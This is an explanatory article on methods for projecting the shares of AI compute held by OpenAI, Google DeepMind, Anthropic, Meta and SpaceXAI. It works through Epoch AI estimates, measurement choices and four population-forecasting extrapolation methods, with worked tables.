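# Projecting the shares of compute, revenue and capability held by competing AI developers

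## What it means to project a developer's share

A share projection estimates what fraction of some total each of several rivals will hold at a later date. Demographers make such projections for the counties of a state, marketing analysts make them for brands, and researchers now make them for AI developers. A typical question is what fraction of the world's AI compute OpenAI will use in 2030, where compute means the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Researchers can also project shares of revenue, or of the top places in a ranking of model capability.

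Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. Forecasting a rise from under a fifth to over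 half in three years requires assumptions, and projecting their share means writing those assumptions down and working out what follows from them.

### Who asks, and why

People who study the pace of AI progress care about developers' shares of compute because more compute has been a large part of why each generation of models is better. A developer can get more compute if the chip industry makes more chips or if the developer takes a larger share of them. Once there is little left to take, as Epoch AI points out, the leading developers' compute can grow no faster than the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI does not predict that progress would stop, since chips would keep improving and the stock would keep growing. But the scaling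 of compute has to slow down in roughly the year when a few developers' combined share gets high, unless AI has sped up the whole economy by then.

Others worry about power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list uneven access to chips and data centres among the ways AI could let one actor, or a small group, acquire enough power to disempower most people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. OpenAI's share of compute is already at least 10 percent. The comparison is loose, because compute is an input and owning a tenth of it does not mean earning a tenth of the income, but it suggests why people who think AI will do much of the world's work look at compute shares.

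Competition authorities have a related concern about whether AI markets will stay contestable over time. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, calls this the critical question, and it is about future shares more than present ones. The brief finds that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, while compute and other key inputs remain strongly concentrated. Projections of capability and compute could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same companies.

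Projections like these are used as evidence in debates over export policy. When the US government decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei was not a strong enough rival to justify concessions. He made the generous assumption that Huawei's chip output would rise fivefold, from 800,000 in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, and still projected that its production of computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. This is a ratio to one competitor rather than a share of a total, but the reasoning is the same.

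### The denominator and the dates

A share is one developer's amount divided by the total for a stated group. Readers need to know that total, the denominator, to interpret the share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is about 11 percent of the roughly 16 million H100e operating worldwide, but 28 percent of the total used by five large US developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

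*Population Forecast Errors* (Rayer, 2008) defines the terms used here for dates, which come from population forecasting. Suppose an analyst knows the compute of those five developers at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and wants to project their shares at the end of 2030.

- The base year, the earliest year whose data enter the projection, is 2024.
- The launch year, the latest year whose data enter it, is 2025.
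- The target year, the year the analyst is projecting, is 2030.
- The base period runs from base year to launch year, here one year.
- The horizon runs from launch year to target year, here five years.

The launch year depends on the data, not on when the analyst makes the projection. Epoch AI released its explorer in September 2026, so for anyone who projected from it that month, more than eight months of the horizon had already passed.

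### Why a share behaves differently from a level

A developer's compute can grow without anyone else losing any, but its share can grow only if someone else's falls, because shares add to 100 percent. When a projection raises one party's share, it is therefore worth checking whose share falls. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about European AI policy, the default projection leaves Europe with slightly over 5 percent of world AI compute in 2031. In a more ambitious variant, Europe reaches 15 percent. Chip factories are already running near full capacity, so the extra chips have to come from other regions. About 9 percentage points of Europe's gain come from the United States and most of the rest from China.

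It also follows that a developer can grow very fast and still lose ground. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the compute supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the compute Meta owns will grow about sevenfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027, from 1.1 million to 7.5 million H100e. Over the same three years Meta's share slips from 12 percent to 9 percent, because the world's total grows nearly twelvefold. (Dean's figures do not quite agree with each other: 7.5 million is 7.5 percent of the 100 million H100e he projects for the world, and 9 percent would be 9 million. Meta loses share either way.)

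The arithmetic behind this is short. Write x for the developer's amount, T for the total and s = x/T for the share. Then from one year to the next

s₁/s₀ = (x₁/x₀) ÷ (T₁/T₀)

or in words, the growth of a share equals the developer's own growth divided by the growth of the total. Take a developer with 10 of the world's 100 chips. A year later it has 30 and the world has 200. It has tripled, the world has doubled, and its share has grown by 3/2 = 1.5, from 10 percent to 15 percent.

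Growth here means the factor by which something multiplies. People used to national accounts tend to subtract percentages instead, which is close enough when economies grow by 3 or 4 percent a year and badly wrong for AI. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, by Epoch AI's estimates. Those are increases of 300 percent and 200 percent, and subtracting them would suggest that OpenAI's share doubles every year. Dividing gives 4/3, so the share grows by a third. (Subtraction does work exactly on the logarithms of the growth factors, which is one reason to project in logarithms.)

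The same identity also gives a company's compute from its share and the world total. Dean projects that the world's compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share by a factor of 1.5, and multiplies the two to get a factor of about 3.4 a year for that company's compute.

Small differences in these ratios can move a projected date by about a year. Dwarkesh Patel, hosting the interview, sketches a trend in which the world's compute, measured in gigawatts of power, doubles every year while the leading labs' compute triples, so their share grows 1.5 times a year. Starting from Epoch AI's 15 to 20 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, the share would pass one half during 2028 at that rate. At Epoch AI's growth factor of 4/3, it would pass one half between early 2029 and early 2030. It is hard to tell a growth factor of 1.33 from one of 1.5 using two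 or three years of uncertain estimates.

One complication is that the total includes the developer. The total's growth is the average of everyone's growth, weighted by current share, so the larger a developer's share, the more its own growth raises the total's and the harder the total is to outgrow. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, two companies that together hold 20 percent of the world's compute quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. For that to happen, everyone else's compute must grow 2.75 times in the first year but only about 1.3 times in the fifth. In a sixth year at the same rates, the two companies would hold 112 percent of the world's compute. The two growth rates therefore cannot both last, and anyone making a projection has to state which one will change.

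### Projections and forecasts

Demographers distinguish between a projection, which is what follows from a set of assumptions, and a forecast, which is what the forecaster thinks will most likely happen. By the convention Rayer describes, a projection is always correct unless there is a mistake in the calculation. For example, "If OpenAI's compute quadruples next year and the world's triples, OpenAI's share will grow by a third" is a projection, and it will still be correct if compute grows at different rates.

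Readers mostly ignore the distinction between projections and forecasts. Rayer uses the two words interchangeably, and gives as his reason a 1972 remark by the demographer Nathan Keyfitz: "a demographer makes a projection, and his reader uses it as a forecast". Smith and Sincich (1992), in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*, also treat projections as forecasts, and score them by how far they missed the population that officials later counted or estimated. This seems fair, because a projection that follows correctly from its assumptions is still of little use to a planner deciding where to build a school if the population turns out differently.

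Publishing several projections side by side does not solve the problem either. Keyfitz observed in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* that official forecasters usually do this and let the reader choose, but that a reader who picks the projection whose numbers he prefers might as well pick from random numbers.

Work on AI often moves from projection to forecast. Patel says that by late 2028 OpenAI and Anthropic will control most usable compute "if this trend continues, and I see nothing that's stopping it". The condition makes this a projection, but adding that he sees nothing stopping the trend turns it into a forecast. Later in the same conversation he does mention things that might stop it. To get that much compute, the two labs would have to pay far more than the current $10–15 million per megawatt. They may also hold back their best models for safety reasons,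 which would reduce the revenue they use to buy compute.

Something similar has happened to Dean's figures. He projects that OpenAI's share of the world's compute will rise from 5 percent to 20 percent by the end of 2027, but he warns that he has simply assumed OpenAI stays in the lead and that the numbers illustrate that case. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, then argues that the leading American project "will use" 15 to 20 percent of world compute and the Chinese project 10 percent, and forecasts a modest American lead. The post states its assumptions about chip sanctions and how far each country pools its compute, but a reader who sees only the percentages will take them for predictions. The best protection is probably to print the assumption next to the number every time.

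### Where the methods come from

Hardly anyone has developed methods specifically for projecting the shares of AI companies, and there is little need to, since other fields have worked on the same problem for decades. The closest match is the ratio method in small-area population forecasting. Smith and Sincich describe it as expressing a smaller area's population as a proportion of a larger area's, extending the past trend in that proportion, and applying the result to a separate projection for the larger area. The method needs very little change to treat a developer as the smaller area and the world as the larger one. Forecasters in this field have also tested their methods unusually well. Rayer, for example, tested several of these techniques on 2,482 US counties, using census data covering the whole twentieth century.

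Regional economists contributed shift-share analysis, which splits the change in a region's employment into the part that national growth accounts for, the part due to the region's mix of industries, and a remainder specific to the region. Marketing researchers contributed models in which the shares of competing brands respond to factors such as price but always add to 100 percent. A population forecaster who treats each county separately has to impose that constraint afterwards.

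AI is growing much faster than the things these fields usually project. A county whose population doubles in a decade is growing unusually fast, but OpenAI's compute has been doubling about every six months. Rayer found that population projections were least accurate for places that were growing or shrinking fast. The same formulas work for AI, but the errors will probably be larger than those demographers have measured.

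### The order of the work

A complete projection goes through these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Choose what to count and which denominator to use, then measure each developer's share in the base year and the launch year.
2. Extend the shares to the target year with a few simple methods, and compare the answers.
3. Keep the results possible, so that no share falls below zero or passes 100 percent and all of them still add up.
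4. Build the shares a second time from chip supply, spending and signed contracts.
5. Do the same for revenue, usage and capability, if the question is about more than compute.
6. Change the base year and the assumed trend to see how far the result moves.
7. Put a range on the projection.
8. Compare earlier projections with what actually happened.

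## Choosing what to count and measuring the starting shares

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Its share of the world's AI compute was 9 percent by one reasonable count, 15 percent by another, and close to zero if only the chips it owns are counted. That share has recently grown by about a third a year, and at that rate it would take nearly two years to go from 9 percent to 15. A loose definition of compute share can therefore distort a projection as much as a bad growth assumption.

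### Chips owned or chips used

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (an AI-focused cloud company), and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership data counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the developer's, according to its *FAQ*. On that basis, the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google owns around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

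Companies rarely say how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates their purchases from the sellers' revenue. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have shrunk during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are simpler to allocate, because Epoch AI assigns all of them to the company that designed them.

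Ownership is the right thing to count when asking which companies could refuse to supply compute or which ones a regulator would have to deal with, but use is what matters when asking who can train the strongest models. The two can differ widely even within one company. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute, but its AI lab, DeepMind, uses only about half of what Google has running, or about 10 percent of the world's operating total.

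Shares of use can also change much faster, because a contract is enough to change them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). No chips changed owner, but applying the deal to the five developers' end-2025 figures would move 4 to 5 percentage points of share from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

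Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in the entry for September 2024, when xAI was still running it. The column evidently records the current user. An analyst who used it to reconstruct past shares would credit Anthropic with 100,000 H100s that xAI was using.

### Chips sold or chips operating

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e for the world at the end of 2025 counts chips that vendors had delivered. Before the chips can run, someone has to build them into servers, install the servers and connect the power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. If the lag is one quarter everywhere, the chips operating at the end of 2025 are those vendors had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, the total is about 12 million.

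| World total at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 | 8.7% |
| Operating, one-quarter lag | 16 | 10.9% |
| Operating, two-quarter lag | 12 | 14.5% |

A three-month delay matters much more here than in an industry growing by a few percent a year, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a large part of it was only months old.

The figure for OpenAI comes from data centres that were already running, so it should be divided by the total number of operating chips. Dividing it by chips sold understates OpenAI's share. Estimates for Google and Meta start from purchases, so the analyst has to apply the lag between purchase and operation to their chips as well as to the total.

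A single lag for the whole industry is itself a simplification. Epoch AI gives the extreme case of an industry where two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into service at once. If the stock triples every year, the chips in operation are then 1/3 of today's stock plus 2/3 of last year's, which was a third as large:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or 56 percent of all chips sold.

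A uniform one-year delay would give 33 percent. Nobody has good data on how delays vary, and the real spread is surely narrower than this, but it means the 12 million figure could be too low even if long delays are common.

The world total also changes when researchers correct it. It covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract chips that have gone out of service, on the grounds that older chips are a small part of such a fast-growing stock. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip sales. Three weeks later it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip ownership puts the excess at around 1 million H100e, or 5 percent of the total.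 Removing the duplicates raised the share of every company on the list by about a twentieth, although the actual number of chips had not changed. An analyst who compares a 2024 share from an old download with a 2025 share from a new one will mistake such corrections for growth.

### Rated speed or electric power

China holds about 5 percent of the world's AI compute measured in H100e and about 11 percent measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031 gives both figures and explains that they differ because Chinese companies' chips need more electricity for the same work. According to Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, an H100 draws up to 700 watts. Huawei's Ascend 910B draws 400 watts but has only about 35 percent of an H100's rated speed, so it needs more than 1,100 watts per H100e. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, also draws 400 watts but has 15 percent of the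 speed, so it needs nearly 2,700 watts per H100e.

Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts because its readers have to plan electricity grids. It mostly compares Europe with the United States, and since both buy the same hardware, the choice of unit makes little difference. In a comparison of Chinese and American developers, using gigawatts would double the Chinese share simply because the Chinese developers' chips are less efficient.

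China's 5 percent share also depends on which chips are counted. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including the median estimate would add about 3 percentage points to China's share. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Neither the smuggling estimate nor the ownership data covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

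Chips with the same rated speed can do different amounts of useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for a chip's memory and its communication with other chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while total rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Newer chips presumably gained more in memory and communication than in raw speed. If so, H100e understates the share of the developer with the newest chips, at least for this kind of work.

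"A gigawatt of compute" can mean the rated maximum power of the chips alone, the power that all the computing equipment draws (IT power), or the power that the whole site draws, including cooling. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated maximum of its chips. Dividing one developer's IT power by a world total for chips alone would considerably inflate its share.

### Cloud services that run a developer's models

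Many customers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through another company's cloud. A bank might use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, on chips that Microsoft runs. OpenAI earns money from those chips but may not be able to use them for research, so it is debatable whether they count as OpenAI's compute.

Epoch AI follows each company's accounts when deciding whether to count the compute that runs a developer's models on a cloud provider's service. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it, at roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and booked only a fifth of the revenue, so Epoch AI adds nothing for it. This leaves out Microsoft's chips running OpenAI models, which may equal as much as 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet.

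This follows the accounts but treats the two rivals differently. Adding the full 25 percent to OpenAI would raise its share of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025 from 28 to 33 percent. Subtracting the hosted compute from Anthropic instead would put OpenAI at 29 percent. Either correction would put Anthropic's share at about 18 percent, compared with 19 percent in Epoch AI's figures.

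For a question about training and research, it seems better to exclude hosted compute for every developer, because the developer cannot redirect it. The case for counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's has also weakened since April 2026, when the companies renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from those chips.

### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's use

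None of the five developers publishes a list of its chips, so Epoch AI calculates each estimate from quantities such as megawatts, chips per megawatt and speed per chip, and gives every uncertain quantity a range. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result and the range that contains the central 90 percent of results.

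OpenAI has disclosed its year-end power capacity for three years: 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that these figures refer to IT power. In the remaining cases, it divides them by a factor between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove cooling and other site loads. After allowing for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's number, it gets a median of 1.95 GW.

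To convert megawatts into H100e, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI uses. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. A megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or newer GB200 chips worth about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's mix of older and newer chips averages roughly 890 H100e per megawatt, which gives the 1.74 million H100e.

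The estimate from power can be checked against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time, close to the figure from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000, though the intervals overlap. Epoch AI reasonably prefers the power estimate, because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity, whereas spending covers the whole year.

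The choice between power and spending figures determines whether OpenAI's share of the five developers' compute rose or fell in 2025. Its share rose from 26 to 28 percent using the power figures, but fell from 32 to 27 percent using the spending figures for OpenAI and leaving the other developers' figures unchanged.

**Anthropic.** The main evidence for the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. A competitor's estimate may be biased, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e.

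Anthropic looks smaller relative to OpenAI when measured by spending than by power. It had about 74 percent of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025, going by the memo, but its reported cloud bill for that year, $6.8 billion, was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper. Forty-two percent of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100e. Project Rainier, the set of Amazon data centres built for Anthropic, probably accounted for 500,000 to 700,000 on its own, and Anthropic was also renting large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. The power figure therefore looks more accurate.

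For the end of 2024 nobody has published a power figure, and Epoch AI has to use spending. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. From these totals Epoch AI infers that it was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended, and it assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e.

Anthropic's growth in 2025 therefore compares an estimate based on spending with one based on power. The growth factor is 5.7, the highest of the five, and some of that could be due to the change of method. It is hard to guess which way any error runs, since spending gave a higher estimate than power for OpenAI in 2024.

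**Google DeepMind.** Google's total chip count is fairly well known, but DeepMind's share of it is not. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of them, or 3.42 million, were operating. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI attributes to DeepMind 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the half that Google keeps for internal use. The average is 46 percent, or about 1.58 million of the operating H100e.

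Some evidence supports the 57 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for all research and development. SemiAnalysis estimates that 40 percent of all Google's compute goes to training at DeepMind. Epoch AI points out that this estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave only a tenth of Google's compute for search, advertising, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else outside the cloud business. There is no official split for 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind had between 25 and 75 percent, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

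Epoch AI estimates the compute of Meta Superintelligence Labs in much the same way. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were operating. Much of this operating capacity runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, which Epoch AI does not count as frontier AI. Analysts estimate the lab's share at around half, so Epoch AI uses a median just above 50 percent and a range of 33 to 80 percent. It then adds a little rented capacity, for a total of 996,000 H100e. For 2024, Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, which gives a lower bound.

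**SpaceXAI** is the best measured of the five. Most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, which held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. SpaceX has largely disclosed what these data centres contain. It is still unclear whether part of a further cluster was already running and how much cloud capacity the company rented.

### The five developers' shares

The amounts in this table are in thousands of H100e, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Each share is the developer's median divided by the sum of the five medians.

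| Developer | End of 2024 | Share | End of 2025 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 26.3% | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 28.4% | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 28.6% | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 25.8% | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 14.3% | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 19.4% | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 16.9% | 996 (606–1,638) | 16.3% | 4.0× |
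| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 13.8% | 615 (551–700) | 10.0% | 3.0× |
| Total | 1,466 | | 6,127 | | 4.2× |

Epoch AI's pages differ slightly on two of these numbers. The table follows the post that launched the dataset, which lists SpaceXAI at 615,000 for the end of 2025. The documentation lists it at 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Using the higher figure would raise SpaceXAI's share from 10.0 to 10.3 percent. OpenAI's figure for the end of 2024 is 386,000 in the post and 384,000 in the documentation, which makes no practical difference.

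For the end of 2023, Epoch AI's post gives a number only for OpenAI (103,000 H100e) and shows the other four developers as bars on a chart, so the base period is only one year long. No newer release had extended that period by early December 2026, when Epoch AI's *Downloads* still dated the dataset to 9 September.

Three of the five developers lost share of the group's combined compute during 2025. SpaceXAI's share fell from 13.8 to 10.0 percent even though its compute tripled. Its share of the world's compute stayed about the same, because the world total also roughly tripled. DeepMind and Meta also lost share of the group's compute, but their shares of the world's compute grew.

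The five developers together had about 38 percent of the 16 million H100e then operating, and the rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller developers and scientific computing. Analysts need the world total to estimate how much the leaders can still expand, because it includes the compute the leaders could take over. The five developers' combined total is more informative about the contest among them, and using it avoids having to guess the world's deployment lag.

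The weakness of a named group is that its shares add to 100 percent whatever happens outside it. If a Chinese developer or Amazon's own lab overtook all five, the table would not change. Epoch AI (2026) says it began with US developers because it knows the American industry better, and that leading Chinese labs would in principle belong in the dataset too.

The intervals are wide enough to change the ranking of the developers. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. With the other four developers held at their medians, its share ranges from 18 to 36 percent, which would make it a distant third at the low end and a clear leader at the high end. SpaceXAI's share, calculated the same way, ranges only from 9 to 11 percent.

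Some of the errors are also correlated. Epoch AI's figures for DeepMind and Meta both depend on how quickly companies install the chips they buy, whereas OpenAI's disclosed power is for data centres that are already running. If installation was as slow as Epoch AI's ranges allow, DeepMind and Meta would both have less compute than the table shows, and OpenAI's share would be about 31 percent instead of 28, even though the estimate of its own compute would hardly change.

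## Extending past shares: four methods on the same numbers

Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute rose from 14.3 to 19.4 percent during 2025. Four simple ways of extending that change to 2030 give shares of about 19, 21, 45 and 56 percent. All four start from the same ten numbers (each developer's compute at the end of 2024 and 2025) and differ only in what they hold constant.

Three of them (constant-share, share-of-growth and shift-share) are versions of the ratio method from population forecasting. The separate-growth method instead extends each developer's own growth and works out the shares at the end. The formulas below follow Rayer, who writes small letters for the smaller area and capitals for the larger one:

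- p is one developer's compute.
- P is the five developers' combined compute.
- x is the number of years in the horizon.
- y is the number of years in the base period.

With base year 2024, launch year 2025 and target year 2030, x is 5 and y is 1.

### What each method holds constant

The constant-share method gives each developer the same fraction of the total in the target year as it had in the launch year:

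p(target) = [p(launch) ÷ P(launch)] × P(target)

Anthropic had 1.190 million of the group's 6.127 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 19.4 percent. In this projection its compute grows at the same pace as the group's total, so its share stays at 19.4 percent in every year, including 2030.

Under the share-of-growth method, each developer keeps taking the same fraction of new compute as it took in the base period:

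p(target) = p(launch) + [(p(launch) − p(base)) ÷ (P(launch) − P(base))] × (P(target) − P(launch))

The five developers added 4.661 million H100e in 2025, and Anthropic added 981,000 of those, or 21.0 percent. If the group's total triples every year, it will reach 6.127 million × 3⁵, or about 1,489 million H100e, by 2030. If Anthropic gets 21.0 percent of the 1,483 million added, it will gain 312 million. With the 1.2 million it started with, it will have 313 million, or 21.0 percent of the total.

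The shift-share method extends the change in the share itself. Every year the share moves by as many percentage points as it did, on average, in the base period:

p(target) = P(target) × [p(launch) ÷ P(launch) + (x ÷ y) × (p(launch) ÷ P(launch) − p(base) ÷ P(base))]

Anthropic gained 5.17 points in 2025, so its share in 2030 is 19.4 + 5 × 5.17, or 45.3 percent.

The separate-growth method ignores the total and projects each developer at its own past growth rate, which is what demographers call exponential extrapolation:

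p(target) = p(launch) × e^(rx), where r = ln[p(launch) ÷ p(base)] ÷ y

The analyst then adds up the five results and divides each one by the sum. With a one-year base period, the formula multiplies by last year's growth factor five times. Anthropic's factor was 5.69, which takes it from 1.19 million to about 7.1 billion H100e. The five together reach 12.8 billion, so Anthropic's share is 55.7 percent.

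Each of these assumptions fits a different way that developers might get chips. Shares would stay constant if cloud companies handed out new capacity in proportion to existing contracts. A developer would keep a constant share of growth if chip suppliers and cloud companies divided new capacity the same way every year, regardless of what customers already had. Separate growth rates make sense if each developer's compute depends on its own revenue and fundraising, and it can always find more to buy. It is harder to think of a mechanism that would move a share by the same number of points every year. The shift-share method is probably best seen as a straight line through two points, which is reasonable over a short horizon.

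### Which methods need a separate projection of the total

Rayer notes that all three ratio methods need an independent projection of the larger area. This is true when projecting how many H100e a developer will have. To project only the developer's share, the constant-share and shift-share methods need no total, because P(target) cancels when the analyst divides by it. The share-of-growth method still needs one, because its result depends on how much new compute there is compared with the old.

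Rayer got his totals by averaging a straight-line and an exponential projection of the US population. This is a sensible compromise for a population that grows slowly. For the five developers, the straight line gives 29 million H100e in 2030 and the exponential gives 7.8 billion. The average, 3.9 billion, is about half the exponential projection because the straight-line figure is too small to affect it much.

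It seems better to choose a growth factor and state it. Tripling each year is close to the recent growth rate, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. But tripling may be too high for the next five years. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5 times a year. Anthropic's projected share in 2030 is 21.0 percent with either growth factor.

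The separate-growth method needs no outside total, but the total it produces is worth checking against one. If the 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025 triple every year, the world will have 432 million at the end of 2028. The separate projections for the five developers add up to 547 million by then, which is more than the world total. The shares still look reasonable because each projection is divided by the developers' sum, not by the world total.

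### The results side by side

The table applies all four methods to all five developers. It illustrates the methods and is not a forecast, because every column extends a single year's change between uncertain estimates. Shares are percentages of the five developers' combined compute, and some column totals differ from 100 by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Developer | Constant-share, 2028 and 2030 | Share-of-growth, 2028 | Share-of-growth, 2030 | Shift-share, 2028 | Shift-share, 2030 | Separate-growth, 2028 | Separate-growth, 2030 |
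|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 9.4 |
| Anthropic | 19.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.9 | 45.3 | 40.2 | 55.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 | −1.4 | −9.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The projected leader, as well as the size of the lead, depends on the method. With constant shares or constant shares of growth, OpenAI stays ahead indefinitely. Anthropic overtakes it during 2027 under separate growth and at the very end of 2028 under shift-share. The choice of method matters much less for the end of 2026, when Anthropic's projected share ranges from 19.4 to 25.6 percent across the four methods.

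Shift-share projects a negative share for SpaceXAI, which is impossible. SpaceXAI's share fell 3.8 points in 2025, to 10.0 percent. If it keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero in August 2028 and minus 1.4 percent at the end of that year. If the group's total triples every year, that is about minus 2.3 million H100e, even though SpaceXAI's compute tripled in the base period.

Adding up the column does not reveal the mistake. Shares add to 100 percent in both the base year and the launch year, so the changes between them add to zero, as does any multiple of those changes. The projected shares therefore always add to 100 percent. In 2030, the other four developers hold 109 percent between them, offsetting SpaceXAI's minus 9. An analyst has to check each share separately, or project something that cannot go below zero, such as the odds.

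OpenAI's share under separate growth does something less obvious. It rises from 28.4 percent in 2025 to 30.0 percent in 2027, then falls to 25.6 percent in 2030, even though OpenAI's compute grows by the same factor of 4.52 every year. What changes is the growth of the total. As Anthropic gets larger, its factor of 5.69 counts for more in the group's average, and the total grows faster every year:

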